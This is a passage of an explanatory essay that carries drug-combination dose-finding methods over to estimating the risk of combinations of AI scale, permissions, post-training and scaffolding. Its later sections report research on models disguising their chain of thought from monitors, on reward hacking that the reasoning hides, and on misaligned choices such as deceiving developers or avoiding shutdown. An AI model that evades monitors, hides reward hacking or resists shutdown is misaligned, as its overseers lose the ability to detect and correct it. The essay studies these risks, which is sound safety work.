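Under ordering 1, the probability of these results, leaving out a constant that is the same for both orderings, is

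(1 − 0.1ᵃ)³ × (1 − 0.2ᵃ)³ × (0.3ᵃ)² × (1 − 0.3ᵃ)

Under ordering 1, the likelihood is highest at a ≈ 1.016, where it equals 0.0235. Ordering 2 swaps the 0.2 and the 0.3, and its highest likelihood is 0.0082, at a ≈ 0.917. The probability of ordering 1 is therefore 0.0235 / (0.0235 + 0.0082), or about 74%. The investigators pick ordering 1 and give the next cohort high A with low B, the combination whose estimated toxicity risk under that ordering is closest to 20%. If they had picked ordering 2, the next cohort would have received low A with high B, the combination on which two of three patients had just had toxicities.

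The estimate of 29.4% for that combination is low, given that two of three patients had toxicities. With nine patients and one parameter, the estimate still depends heavily on the guesses, so trials use safety limits in addition to the curve.

The calculation above uses the best-fitting value of *a*, as Chen and Mozgunov do. That value exists only once at least one patient has had a toxicity and at least one has not, so this version follows a fixed path up the grid until the first toxicity, then starts using the curves. Mozgunov and colleagues instead put a prior distribution on *a*, which lets them use the curves starting with the first cohort.

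POCRM's main attraction is its single parameter. In the trial that Mozgunov and colleagues planned, a model with separate terms for each drug, the schedule and their interactions would have needed at least five parameters, which are hard to estimate from the small samples in phase 1. POCRM represents uncertainty about the drugs' relative strength only through its list of orderings, so its results depend heavily on that list.

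### Which orderings belong on the list

For two drugs, investigators usually use six orderings that Wages and Mark Conaway recommended in 2013, which run across the grid by rows, by columns and along the diagonals. Chen and Mozgunov tested them on a three-by-three grid with a target of 30% and 60 simulated patients per trial. Over nine scenarios, designs using the six orderings found the right combination in an average of 30.2% of trials, against an estimated ceiling of 31.2% for any design. But when the right combination was in the middle of the grid, they found it in only 15.1% of trials, against a ceiling of 26.1%.

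More patients would not have closed the gap, because none of the six orderings placed the target combination correctly for that scenario, after every safer combination and before every more toxic one. The order within each of those two groups does not matter. Chen and colleagues prove that, with suitable starting guesses, POCRM settles on the right combination as the number of patients grows if and only if the list has at least one ordering that places the target correctly. If a more toxic combination comes before the target, the method has trouble escalating past it. If a safer one comes after the target, the method has trouble coming back down from it.

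In one simulated scenario for the Stanford plan, 16 of the 148 possible risk orderings were correct. When the design considered all 148, the share of simulated trials that found the right combination rose to 100% by 1,000 patients. When it considered only the 16 correct orderings, that share was about 10 percentage points higher in small trials than with all 148. When it considered only the 132 incorrect ones, the share stayed at about 20% regardless of trial size.

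Nobody knows the true scenario in advance, so the list of orderings has to cover all of them. This is feasible because two scenarios need the same orderings if they share the same target and the same set of safer combinations, which leaves only 47 distinct cases for the Stanford plan. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues starts with any one ordering and goes through the cases. If no ordering on the list fits a case, it adds one with the safer combinations first, in any permitted order, then the target, then the rest. This gave 28 orderings. The algorithm then searches for the smallest subset that still covers every case. Over ten runs, it found subsets of eight to ten orderings.

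With 60 patients, these lists found the right combination in 51.7% of simulated trials on average, almost as often as all 148 orderings did (52.4%). A list of four orderings chosen to miss some of the cases found it in 45.1%. That list beat every other in three of the twelve scenarios but did badly in others. In one scenario, it found the right combination in 14.0% of trials, compared with 44.5% for the best list. A developer who tested a list on a few convenient scenarios could easily miss this fault.

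The list of orderings is short only on small grids. Chen and colleagues needed 232 orderings for three drugs at two, three and four levels. For four AI axes at two levels, the last column of the earlier table gives a lower limit. Each ordering has one combination in ninth place and one set of eight before it, so it can cover only one of the 4 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 12 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 68 cases in which the target comes ninth. A list that covers every case therefore needs at least 68 orderings of the 16 combinations. Chen and colleagues want short lists partly so that clinicians can go through every ordering and understand how each differs from the others, and few teams would do that for 68 orderings.

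### Averaging over the orderings

In the worked example, the chosen ordering had a 74% probability, which left a 26% chance that the discarded one was right. When the probabilities are closer, a single result can change which ordering is most probable, and the estimates then change abruptly.

Kovačević, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian model averaging for partial ordering continual reassessment methods*, found that a combination's estimated risk of toxicity can rise after a patient has no toxicity. Their second simulated trial had two drugs, at three and two doses, and a target toxicity rate of 40%. After eleven patients, none of the candidate orderings had a probability above 20%. The twelfth patient received the lowest dose of drug A with the higher dose of drug B and had no toxicity. This should have slightly lowered the estimated risk of every combination above it, but the estimate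 for the combination with the next dose of drug A rose from 49% to 56% because a different ordering had become the most probable. In 21 of 24 simulated settings, more than 90% of trials had at least one estimate that moved in the wrong direction.

The proposed remedy is to average the estimates from all the orderings, weighting each ordering by its probability. In the worked example, the estimate for high A with low B becomes 0.74 × 19.5% + 0.26 × 33.2%, or about 23%, and the estimate for low A with high B becomes about 28%. The next cohort would still receive the same combination, but a change in which ordering is most probable would now shift the estimates only slightly. In the simulations, averaging reduced the share of trials with a wrong-way change to at most about 3%. It also found the right combination 5.2 percentage points more often and recommended overly toxic ones 4.9 points less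 often.

Kovačević and colleagues also reran the neratinib and temsirolimus trial using its real results, adding simulated ones where a design chose combinations that the original trial had rarely or never used. After one toxicity, POCRM raised its estimated toxicity risk for the combination involved from 33% to 68%, but lowered it from 8% to 3% for a combination known to be safer. Averaging moved no estimates in the wrong direction in that trial. A review committee that sees a safer dose's estimated risk fall after a toxicity may stop trusting the model and overrule it even when it is right.

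### A trial of two drugs and a schedule

Mozgunov and colleagues describe what it took to use POCRM in a trial. The drug company Merck KGaA wanted to combine niraparib, an approved cancer drug, with a new drug called M1774. Two doses of niraparib, five doses of M1774, and two schedules for M1774 gave 20 possible regimens. One schedule was daily, and the other included breaks that made it about half as intensive. The aim was to find a regimen with a toxicity rate between 20% and 35%.

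The clinicians could rank some pairs that the partial order leaves open. For example, they were confident that 90 mg of M1774 every day was more toxic than 130 mg with breaks, because the weekly total was higher and the schedule more intensive. They had no opinion on other pairs. The statisticians offered 14 orderings, and the clinicians accepted 10. They rejected one of the standard orderings from the literature because it did not fit their knowledge that niraparib was considerably more toxic than the low doses of M1774.

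The statisticians first presented each ordering as a string of 20 regimen numbers, which was cumbersome. They then described the assumption behind each ordering in words, such as that the niraparib dose matters most, then the schedule, then the total amount of M1774, and drew it as arrows across the grid. To weight the orderings, they asked the clinicians to compare pairs of regimens rather than to give a probability for each ordering. The clinicians thought it 90% likely, for instance, that 30 mg every day was more toxic than 60 mg with breaks. A computer search then weighted the ten orderings to match all these answers as closely as possible. For this pair, the weights implied a probability of 88%.

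The team added limits of its own. For example, after even one toxicity in a cohort, the next cohort could not receive a higher dose of niraparib or a higher total dose of M1774. The model gave the safety committee a set of admissible regimens, and the committee could choose among them or overrule the model. The US and UK drug regulators reviewed the design, and the trial was enrolling patients when Mozgunov and colleagues published.

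In simulations of 20 scenarios with 48 patients each, the design recommended a regimen in the intended range 68% of the time and an overly toxic one 21% of the time. For the common "3+3" rule, which assumes a single fixed ranking, the rates were 47% and 31%, though it used only 11 to 21 patients on average. Averaging over the orderings instead of picking one led to a recommendation in the intended range about as often (70%) and an overly toxic one less often (15%), but it found the best regimen in 34% of trials, against 39% for picking one. The gain in accuracy that Kovačević and colleagues report may therefore depend on the setting. This comparison also put averaging at a disadvantage, because the other parameters had been tuned for picking one ordering.

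The design can perform badly when clinicians are confident in the wrong ranking. In one scenario, where the best regimen combined the lower niraparib dose with the highest M1774 dose, the design recommended an overly toxic regimen 33% of the time and the best one 8% of the time. The clinicians had given low weight to the orderings that fitted this scenario, and data from 48 patients did not always correct this.

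Other trials have used POCRM where the order was unclear for simpler reasons. In *An Open Label, Adaptive, Phase 1 Trial of High‐Dose Oral Nitazoxanide* (2021), which tested a possible COVID-19 treatment in healthy volunteers, the investigators were unsure how some dosing strategies ranked by toxicity. Their model covered 1,500 mg twice a day, 1,000 mg three times a day (the same daily total), and an uneven split. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* (2024) describes a head and neck cancer trial, ADePT-DDR, that used a version of POCRM for side effects that may appear late. *Dose-finding designs for cell therapy cancer clinical trials evaluating drug-combinations* (2025) extends the method to cell therapies and models feasibility as well as toxicity.

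### What the method would need from the AI axes

The conditions that follow are inferences from how the method works, not findings about AI systems.

The levels of every axis need a clear order. Scale has one because computing power is a number. Permissions have one only if each level includes all the rights of the level before. An agent that can edit files but not send email ranks neither above nor below one that can send email but not edit files. The developer could split permissions into two axes, but that would make five axes and raise the number of possible orderings from 1.7 million to 15 quintillion. Reasoning effort comes in steps, but scaffolding has the same problem as permissions, since replacing a long memory with a longer working loop is not a step up or down.

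Post-training is the hardest axis to put in order. Its levels can be ranked by the computing power spent, but not by what the training rewards. For example, the user-ratings signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o update changed the post-training without clearly increasing it. One workaround is to define the levels as checkpoints, each of which adds to the previous one without removing anything.

The method also requires that risk never fall as any axis rises. Whether this holds for the four axes is an empirical question. This condition lets a developer drop every combination above one that has failed, and it guarantees that the true ranking is among the 1,680,384. If raising an axis lowers a particular risk in every combination, the developer can reverse that axis's levels for that risk, but this doesn't work if raising the axis lowers the risk in some combinations and raises it in others.

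Even if both conditions hold, the partial order ranks only 65 of the 120 pairs among the 16 combinations. If the office agent fails with a longer loop and editing rights on the old model, that rules out the three combinations that add a larger model, new post-training or both. But it has no bearing on nine others, including the larger model with new post-training and the old loop and permissions.

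Asking which of two combinations is riskier carries over to AI more easily than the curves do. An engineer who could not assign a probability to a ranking of 16 systems can probably say whether the old model with editing rights is riskier than the new model with read-only access, and how sure they are. But engineers' answers could be as wrong as the clinicians' were in the scenario above, and engineers have less experience to draw on, because nobody has run anything like the separate trials that showed how toxic niraparib is by itself.

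The curves are less useful to an AI developer than to a doctor. POCRM is designed to learn as much as possible from about 50 patients, whereas a developer who has already built all 16 versions can test each one a thousand times and measure most harm rates directly, without guessing a ranking. The ranking still helps when building a version requires another long training run, when the harm is too rare to show up in a thousand tests, or when testing a version is itself dangerous.

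## The boundary of tolerable combinations and how doses interact

Even a correct ranking of the combinations does not show where the tolerable ones end. With one drug, they end at a single dose, but with two drugs they end along a line, because investigators can usually lower the dose of one drug and raise the dose of the other while keeping toxicity at the target rate. This line, called the contour, joins all the mixtures with that rate.

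To compare trial designs, Riviere, Dubois and Zohar (2014), in *Competing designs for drug combination in phase I dose-finding clinical trials*, simulated trials on several invented grids. One of the grids had these true toxicity rates, with a target of 30%:

| | A, dose 1 | A, dose 2 | A, dose 3 | A, dose 4 | A, dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B, dose 3** | 15% | **30%** | 45% | 50% | 60% |
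| **B, dose 2** | 10% | 15% | **30%** | 45% | 55% |
| **B, dose 1** | 5% | 10% | 15% | **30%** | 45% |

Three combinations are exactly on target, and each step up in drug B requires one step down in drug A. On another grid, only the highest doses of both drugs together reach 30%, so there is a single maximum tolerated combination. If doctors can give any amount of each drug, as they often can with infusions, the contour is a continuous curve with infinitely many maximum tolerated combinations.

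Wang, Sayour and Lee (2022), in *Evaluation of Phase I Clinical Trial Designs for Combinational Agents*, compared nine designs that recommend one combination, including the partial-order method. Recommending one combination keeps the next trial simple. But investigators can't use toxicity to choose between points on the contour, and those points may differ in how well they treat the cancer. Tighiouart, Jiménez and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling synergism in early phase cancer trials with drug combination*, therefore argue that investigators should take several combinations forward and compare their benefits.

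Their own design estimates the whole curve. The first two patients get the lowest dose of both drugs. In each later pair, one patient gets a new dose of A with a dose of B that an earlier patient took, and the other gets a new dose of B with an earlier dose of A. Each new dose is the highest that has, according to the model, at most a 25% chance of being too toxic alongside the other drug. This limit rises by five percentage points with each pair until it reaches 50%. Neither drug can go up by more than a fifth of its range at a time. The pairs spread the patients across the grid, whereas a design for finding one combination concentrates them around it.

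### What "no interaction" means

The position of the contour depends on whether the drugs make each other's side effects worse, so the first requirement is a definition of drugs that don't. Suppose a dose of drug A alone causes dose-limiting toxicity with probability pA, and a dose of drug B alone with probability pB. If the drugs act independently, a patient escapes toxicity only by escaping it from both, which has probability (1 − pA)(1 − pB). The joint chance of toxicity is therefore

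p₀ = 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB)

Two doses that each carry a 10% risk have a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Adding the two risks would give 20%, which is close, but for two risks of 60% the sum would be an impossible 120%, while the formula gives 84%.

The Bayesian logistic regression model, which Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed, starts from this rate and adjusts it. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. As *A seamless Phase I/II platform design with a time-to-event efficacy endpoint* presents it,

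odds(p) = odds(p₀) × exp(η × dA × dB)

Here dA and dB are the doses on a standard scale. In *example-combo2*, an example from Novartis's software package OncoBayes2, each is the dose divided by a reference dose, so at the two reference doses the factor is exp(η). A positive η means the drugs make each other more toxic, zero means no interaction, and a negative η means they partly protect against each other's toxicity.

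Suppose the interaction triples the odds (an η of about 1.1). The 19% risk has odds of 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.235. Tripling the odds gives 0.704, which is a risk of 0.704 / 1.704, or about 41%. Two doses that each harm one patient in ten would then together harm about four in ten. The model multiplies odds rather than probabilities because tripling a 40% probability would give an impossible 120%, whereas tripling its odds gives a probability of 67%.

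The same factor causes trouble when η is negative. If the interaction cuts the odds to a third, the estimated joint risk is 7%, below the 10% risk of either drug alone. This contradicts the partial order's assumption that more of a drug is never safer. *Principled Drug-Drug Interaction Terms for Bayesian Logistic Regression Models of Drug Safety* (2023) describes how the error grows with the dose. Each drug's own odds rise only as a power of its dose, but the interaction factor changes exponentially with the product of the two doses and eventually outweighs them.

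For example, take two drugs whose odds of toxicity rise in proportion to the dose, with a risk of 10% each at the reference dose, and set η to −0.5. At the reference doses, the estimated joint risk is 12%. At four times those doses, either drug alone would harm 31% of patients, but the estimated joint risk is 0.04%. A trial that relied on the model could escalate to very toxic doses. The paper proposes a more constrained interaction term, which OncoBayes2 now includes.

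Peter Thall and colleagues had proposed a model with six parameters in 2003. The odds of toxicity for doses x and y are

α₁x^β₁ + α₂y^β₂ + α₃(x^β₁ y^β₂)^β₃

The first two terms are the odds for each drug alone, and the third is the interaction. According to *Escalation strategies for combination therapy Phase I trials*, earlier single-drug trials or physicians' opinions can supply starting estimates for the first four parameters, but Thall and colleagues recommended vague estimates for the last two. All six parameters are positive, so the joint odds are always above the sum of the separate odds. For example, two drugs with a 10% risk each must have a joint risk above 18%, so the model can represent strong synergy but almost no protective interaction.

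Guosheng Yin and Ying Yuan used a copula, a function that builds a joint probability out of separate ones:

p = 1 − {(1 − pA^α)^−γ + (1 − pB^β)^−γ − 1}^(−1/γ)

Here pA and pB are the doctors' guesses of the risk of each drug alone, α and β adjust those guesses, and γ, a positive number, represents the interaction. If both guesses are 10% and correct, a γ close to zero gives the 19% joint risk of independent drugs, and a larger γ lowers it towards 10%. No value of γ can raise it above 19%. To reach 41%, α and β would have to raise the risk of each drug alone to about 23%. The fitted model could then give the right risk for the mixture but count the synergy as toxicity of the separate drugs. This does no harm if the trial only has to find a tolerable mixture, but it would mislead anyone who used the model to decide which drug caused the toxicity.

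### Why small trials learn little about interaction

Tighiouart and colleagues show how the interaction bends the contour. They scale each drug's dose so that 0 is the lowest in the trial and 1 the highest, and let the log-odds of toxicity be β₀ + β₁x + β₂y + β₃xy. Setting the risk equal to the target θ and solving for y gives the contour:

y = (logit θ − β₀ − β₁x) / (β₂ + β₃x)

where logit θ is the logarithm of the odds of θ. If β₃ is zero, the contour is a straight line. If β₃ is positive, it curves inwards towards the low doses.

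In one of the simulated scenarios, the target risk is 33%, the two lowest doses together carry a 1% risk, and the highest dose of either drug with the lowest dose of the other carries a 60% risk. Either drug can go up to 78% of its range while the other stays at its lowest dose. If both go up equally, they can reach only 21% of their ranges with the scenario's β₃ of 40, compared with 39% if β₃ were zero.

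Even without the interaction term β₃, the model can assume a good deal of synergy by the definition above, because it multiplies the two drugs' effects on the odds. If the lowest doses carry a 1% risk and raising either drug alone brings it to 10%, the model without β₃ puts the risk of raising both at 55%, whereas independent action would give 19%.

Small trials rarely provide enough data to determine the size of the interaction. Suppose six patients take the mixture of the two 10% doses and two of them have toxicities. This result would have a probability of 23% if the true risk were 19% and 30% if it were 41%, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. Any excess toxicity could also arise because the risk of one of the drugs alone was underestimated. Investigators also avoid giving high doses of both drugs together, where a strong interaction would be most obvious, to limit the number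 of patients who have toxicities.

Mozgunov, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Using an Interaction Parameter in Model-Based Phase I Trials for Combination Treatments*, point out that such trials usually estimate four to six parameters from 20 to 60 patients, and that the first fit may use only two patients. They simulated 60-patient trials on a grid of 15 combinations, over 20 scenarios. Including the interaction term did not improve the choice of the final combination on average, and it meant that fewer patients received the right one during the trial.

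Tighiouart and colleagues reached a different conclusion for continuous doses and 40 patients. In the scenario just described, the toxicity rate across all simulated trials was 33.6% with the interaction term and 36.1% without it. Omitting the term raised the share of trials whose rate was more than five percentage points above the target from 7.8% to 18.3%. With a stronger interaction, that share rose from 8.1% to 22.3%. In the other two scenarios, the average rate stayed below the target with or without the term.

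These results can be reconciled because a design that has to find one combination needs a model that is accurate only near that point, even if its overall shape is wrong, while a design that estimates the whole contour needs the right shape. The scenarios with the clearest gains also had very strong synergy, and the starting assumptions of Tighiouart and colleagues allowed for synergy but not for protection. Their simulations are good evidence that ignoring a large interaction is dangerous, but not that 40 patients are enough to measure a modest one.

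One response is to use more data on the separate drugs. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* (Daniells, Jaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a drug alone and in combination in parallel, with a three-parameter model fitted to data from both groups. This can give a more precise estimate of how toxic the drug is by itself, but only patients who take both drugs provide evidence about the interaction.

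### Vemurafenib with ipilimumab

A drug interaction can be large enough to show up in ten patients. The melanoma drugs vemurafenib and ipilimumab both reached the US market in 2011. Vemurafenib blocks a mutated protein that drives tumour growth. It often shrinks tumours quickly, but they tend to become resistant. Ipilimumab releases a brake on the immune system. It works slowly, but its benefit can last for years. Doctors had good reason to combine the two, and Fierce Pharma's *Yervoy-Zelboraf combo trial stopped on toxicity worries* mentions that some already did.

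Neither drug on its own often caused serious liver problems. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, reports liver enzymes above five times the normal limit, a sign of liver damage, in 3% of patients on vemurafenib (LiverTox's *Vemurafenib*, 2018) and 1% to 4% of patients on ipilimumab (LiverTox's *Ipilimumab*, 2022). If the drugs acted independently, the rate in patients taking both would be between 4% and 7%.

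*Phase II study of vemurafenib followed by ipilimumab* (Amin, Lawson and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, which its investigators reported in 2013. Six patients took the full dose of vemurafenib, 960 mg twice a day, for four weeks and then added ipilimumab. Four had severe enzyme rises after the first infusion. The investigators lowered the vemurafenib to 720 mg for the next group, but two of its first four patients also had severe rises. The last two patients in that group received only vemurafenib, and the investigators closed the trial to new patients.

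Six of the ten patients who took both drugs had severe enzyme rises. If the true rate had been 7%, the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 57,000. The observed rate of 60% implies that the interaction multiplied the odds of a severe rise by a factor of 20 to 36. Ten patients are too few to estimate this factor precisely, but even a true rate of 26%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, would mean a factor of about 5. The enzyme rises caused no symptoms and went away when the patients stopped the drugs or took steroids.

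According to Fierce Pharma, the investigators concluded that new combinations need careful trials even when both drugs are approved and work in different ways. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* (Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas, 2018) recommends choosing drugs whose side effects do not overlap. These two drugs can both harm the skin, gut and liver, but severe liver effects were so rare with either drug alone that the overlap gave little warning.

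Both mixtures the investigators tried were beyond the contour, so the trial never located it. Lower doses of both drugs might have been tolerable, but perhaps without the benefit. Amin and colleagues changed the timing instead. They gave 46 patients vemurafenib for six weeks, paused for three to ten days, and then gave ipilimumab at 10 mg per kilogram, more than three times the dose in the earlier trial. Two patients (4%) had what the study classified as severe liver toxicity. The study listed enzyme rises separately. For each of the two enzymes, four patients (9%) had a severe rise, still far below 60%.

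Severe skin reactions, however, occurred in 33% of patients, whereas earlier trials had found severe rash in 8% on vemurafenib alone and severe skin reactions in 3% to 4% on the same dose of ipilimumab alone. If the drugs acted independently, the expected rate would be about 12%. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different trials and the vemurafenib figure covers only rash. But it suggests that separating the drugs in time removed most of the interaction in the liver but not the interaction in the skin. A contour therefore holds for one schedule and one kind of harm.

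### Model scale against permissions

Model scale and permissions make a natural pair of axes for an AI contour. The numbers in the grid below are invented for illustration. Each entry is the share of runs in which an office agent does serious harm, such as destroying or leaking records, with post-training and scaffolding held fixed. Each permission level includes the ones to its left. The developer accepts a rate of up to 1%, and entries above that are in bold.

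| | Read files | Also edit files | Also send email outside the company | Also run commands on servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| **Medium model** | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | **2.5%** |
| **Large model** | 0.2% | 0.9% | **3%** | **9%** |
| **Largest model** | 0.6% | **4%** | **11%** | **25%** |

The contour is the staircase between the plain and the bold entries. The small model is tolerable with every permission, the medium model with everything except server commands, the large model only up to editing files, and the largest only if limited to reading. One reason to expect this shape is that a stronger model can do more with the same permissions. It might find a password in one file and use it to open another system, which a weaker model would have failed to do.

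Separate checks would again miss the danger, here in the bottom right corner, because the small model passes with all permissions (0.7%) and the largest model passes with the fewest (0.6%). Drug researchers could predict the joint rate from these two numbers if the axes did not interact, but the formula needs an adjustment for AI. A patient can take one drug without the other, whereas permissions do nothing without a model to use them. The developer has to measure both changes from a baseline system, here the small model that can only read. If p₀₀ is the baseline rate, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with one axis raised, and p₁₁ the rate with both raised, then no interaction means

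1 − p₁₁ = (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁) / (1 − p₀₀)

This predicts 1.2% for the largest model with all permissions. The grid has 25%.

A capability threshold, like the EU AI Act's compute threshold, limits one axis. On this grid, a rule that allowed only the small model would be safe with any permissions but would forbid six of the ten tolerable combinations. A rule that allowed every model except the largest would permit three combinations above the limit. The contour instead gives each model its own ceiling on permissions. To stay within it, a company that moves from the medium model to the large one has to withdraw the model's permission to send email outside the company. If the company keeps the same permissions, as companies may well do in a routine upgrade, the rate of serious harm rises from 0.8% to 3%.

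Thresholds still have advantages. A regulator can check one number before anyone deploys the model, without knowing how each customer will set it up. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over the permissions, so only the last column of the grid matters. On this grid, the developer could then publish only the small model, and the contour would reduce to a single threshold on scale.

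To estimate a real contour, a developer would first have to define serious harm and build a test environment realistic enough for the results to hold in actual use. If risk never falls as either axis rises, the developer does not need to test all 16 combinations. They can start with the small model and all permissions, move to the next larger model after each pass, and remove one permission level after each failure. On the grid above, this finds the whole staircase in seven tests. This order suits a simulated environment, where no one gets hurt, but a doctor could not use it because it starts at the top dose of one drug and deliberately crosses the boundary repeatedly.

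A test needs more runs the closer the combination is to the limit. If 299 runs produce no harm, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 1%. But a combination with a true rate of 0.7% would pass this test only about 12% of the time, so the developer would wrongly reject most combinations just inside the contour. Reliably telling a rate of 0.8% from one of 1% takes about 14,000 runs, which may be practical for short office tasks but not for tasks that take an agent a day each.

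The resulting line would hold only for that post-training and scaffolding, and a new version of either could move it. With all four axes, the boundary is a three-dimensional surface. It may also differ between harms, as it did in the liver and skin results. A larger model might delete fewer files by accident but be better at getting around a restriction, and the developer would then need a separate contour for each harm.

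A doctor aims for the contour, but an AI developer would want to stay well below it, especially for irreversible harms. If a harm must not happen more than once in a million runs, testing for it directly would take about three million runs per combination without the harm occurring. The developer would instead have to extrapolate from milder failures, or from smaller models with fewer permissions, using a formula like those for drugs. The estimated risk would then depend heavily on the interaction term, and the safe combinations provide the least evidence about that term.

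## How strongly the AI axes interact

Only measurements can show whether the boundary for a real AI system bends as sharply as it does in the invented grid of model scale against permissions. Published experiments on scale, post-training and scaffolding mostly vary one or two axes at a time. Some provide evidence about the assumption that risk never falls as an axis rises, and others about how much the effect of one axis depends on the level of another.

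### Whether risk rises along each axis

Several of these experiments concern how readable a model's reasoning is. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers run monitoring programs on it to catch agents planning to cheat or deceive. Unreadable reasoning makes other harms harder to catch, though it does no harm by itself.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tests whether models can control their reasoning when asked. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain keywords. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. The 13 models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning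 that they were breaking the instruction, but kept doing so.

In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at the largest sizes. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they were trained with reinforcement learning. The score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model trained on mathematics problems, dropped by more than a factor of ten during that training. By this measure, risk rises with scale but falls with post-training and with longer reasoning, which is set in the scaffolding.

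OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports the opposite effect for post-training. It found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers also measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, which the March test had not covered. This ability improved with some architecture changes and as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that the model was less uncertain about the next word after pretraining. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

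The two results on reinforcement learning are compatible, because the March one describes a decline in a particular model and the November one describes what can happen. They probably differ because the training rewarded different things. Training a small model on mathematics rewards correct answers, but not obeying instructions about how to phrase the reasoning. Companies that train frontier models reward many kinds of task, including following instructions, and may also train on text from earlier models that had already learned to follow them. This explanation is an inference, and testing it directly would require running both kinds of training on the same base model.

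Google made a similar comparison for a related question. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a forum comment, quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward process put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

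Post-training can also make reasoning more readable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less readable, each through a different kind of training, and it helped all three. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

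The evidence on scale is more consistent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which better base models were reliably better at working without visible reasoning. These results are correlational, and a company that improves its base model usually changes other things too. Factors other than size also matter. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's models.

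The effect of raising reasoning effort depends on which harm is considered. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) agrees with the March result that longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites a study of 13 models in which longer reasoning made them less safe. Raising the reasoning setting may therefore produce an agent that misbehaves more often and is caught more often, so the net effect on harm depends on whether anyone is running the monitor.

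Reasoning effort can therefore stay in the partial order, with its levels reversed for the readability of reasoning, but post-training can't, because the same amount of it can make reasoning more or less readable depending on what it rewards. Even if a developer used checkpoints from one training recipe as the levels of post-training, they would have to test whether the risk rises from earlier to later checkpoints.

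### What pretraining leaves behind after post-training

Post-training may also work differently on different base models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models shared an architecture and had almost the same amount of training data, about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text), but the data differed in its content about AI. The researchers gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

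| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus 1% documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus 1% documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The four models were about equal in size and computing power, so they would all count as the same level of scale, and a rule that limits training compute would treat them alike. Their rates, however, ranged from 9% to 51%.

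The researchers next fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations, then on the same 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, and the model whose pretraining data included documents about well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time. A difference of 25 points therefore remained.

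These figures give a rough estimate of the interaction between pretraining and post-training. On the ordinary model, post-training and the system prompt lowered the rate from 45% to 34%, or 11 points. Adding the documents lowered it to 9%, or 36 points. If the effects added up, the model with both would have a rate of −2%, which is impossible. If each multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, as in the drug models, the rate would be about 6%. The actual rate was 9%, the same as with the documents alone. Without the system prompt, post-training made the model with the documents slightly worse.

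Before post-training, the documents about misaligned AIs made the third model the worst of the four. Afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model, with or without the system prompt. One possible reason that Tice and colleagues mention is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. A developer who ranked the base models by risk and assumed that the ranking would hold after post-training would have been wrong about the third model and the ordinary one.

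The evidence that pretraining limits later training is weaker than the 25-point gap suggests. The safety examples in the post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the scenarios tested for deception and power-seeking. Training aimed at those behaviours might have closed the gap. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning, for which developers now use a great deal of computing power, and they trained each model only once because each run took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip. Although good pretraining improved the outcome of ordinary post-training, it did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

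Tice and colleagues also found that the documents work almost as well when added late in base training. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of base training was two percentage points worse, after post-training, than one trained on them throughout. A developer with a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining could therefore change this part of a base model without repeating a months-long run, which makes it far easier to reverse than model size.

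### Model and scaffolding: large gaps and small ones

More researchers have crossed models with scaffolds, because both are easy to swap. Nearly all of this work measures how many tasks an agent completes rather than how much harm it does.

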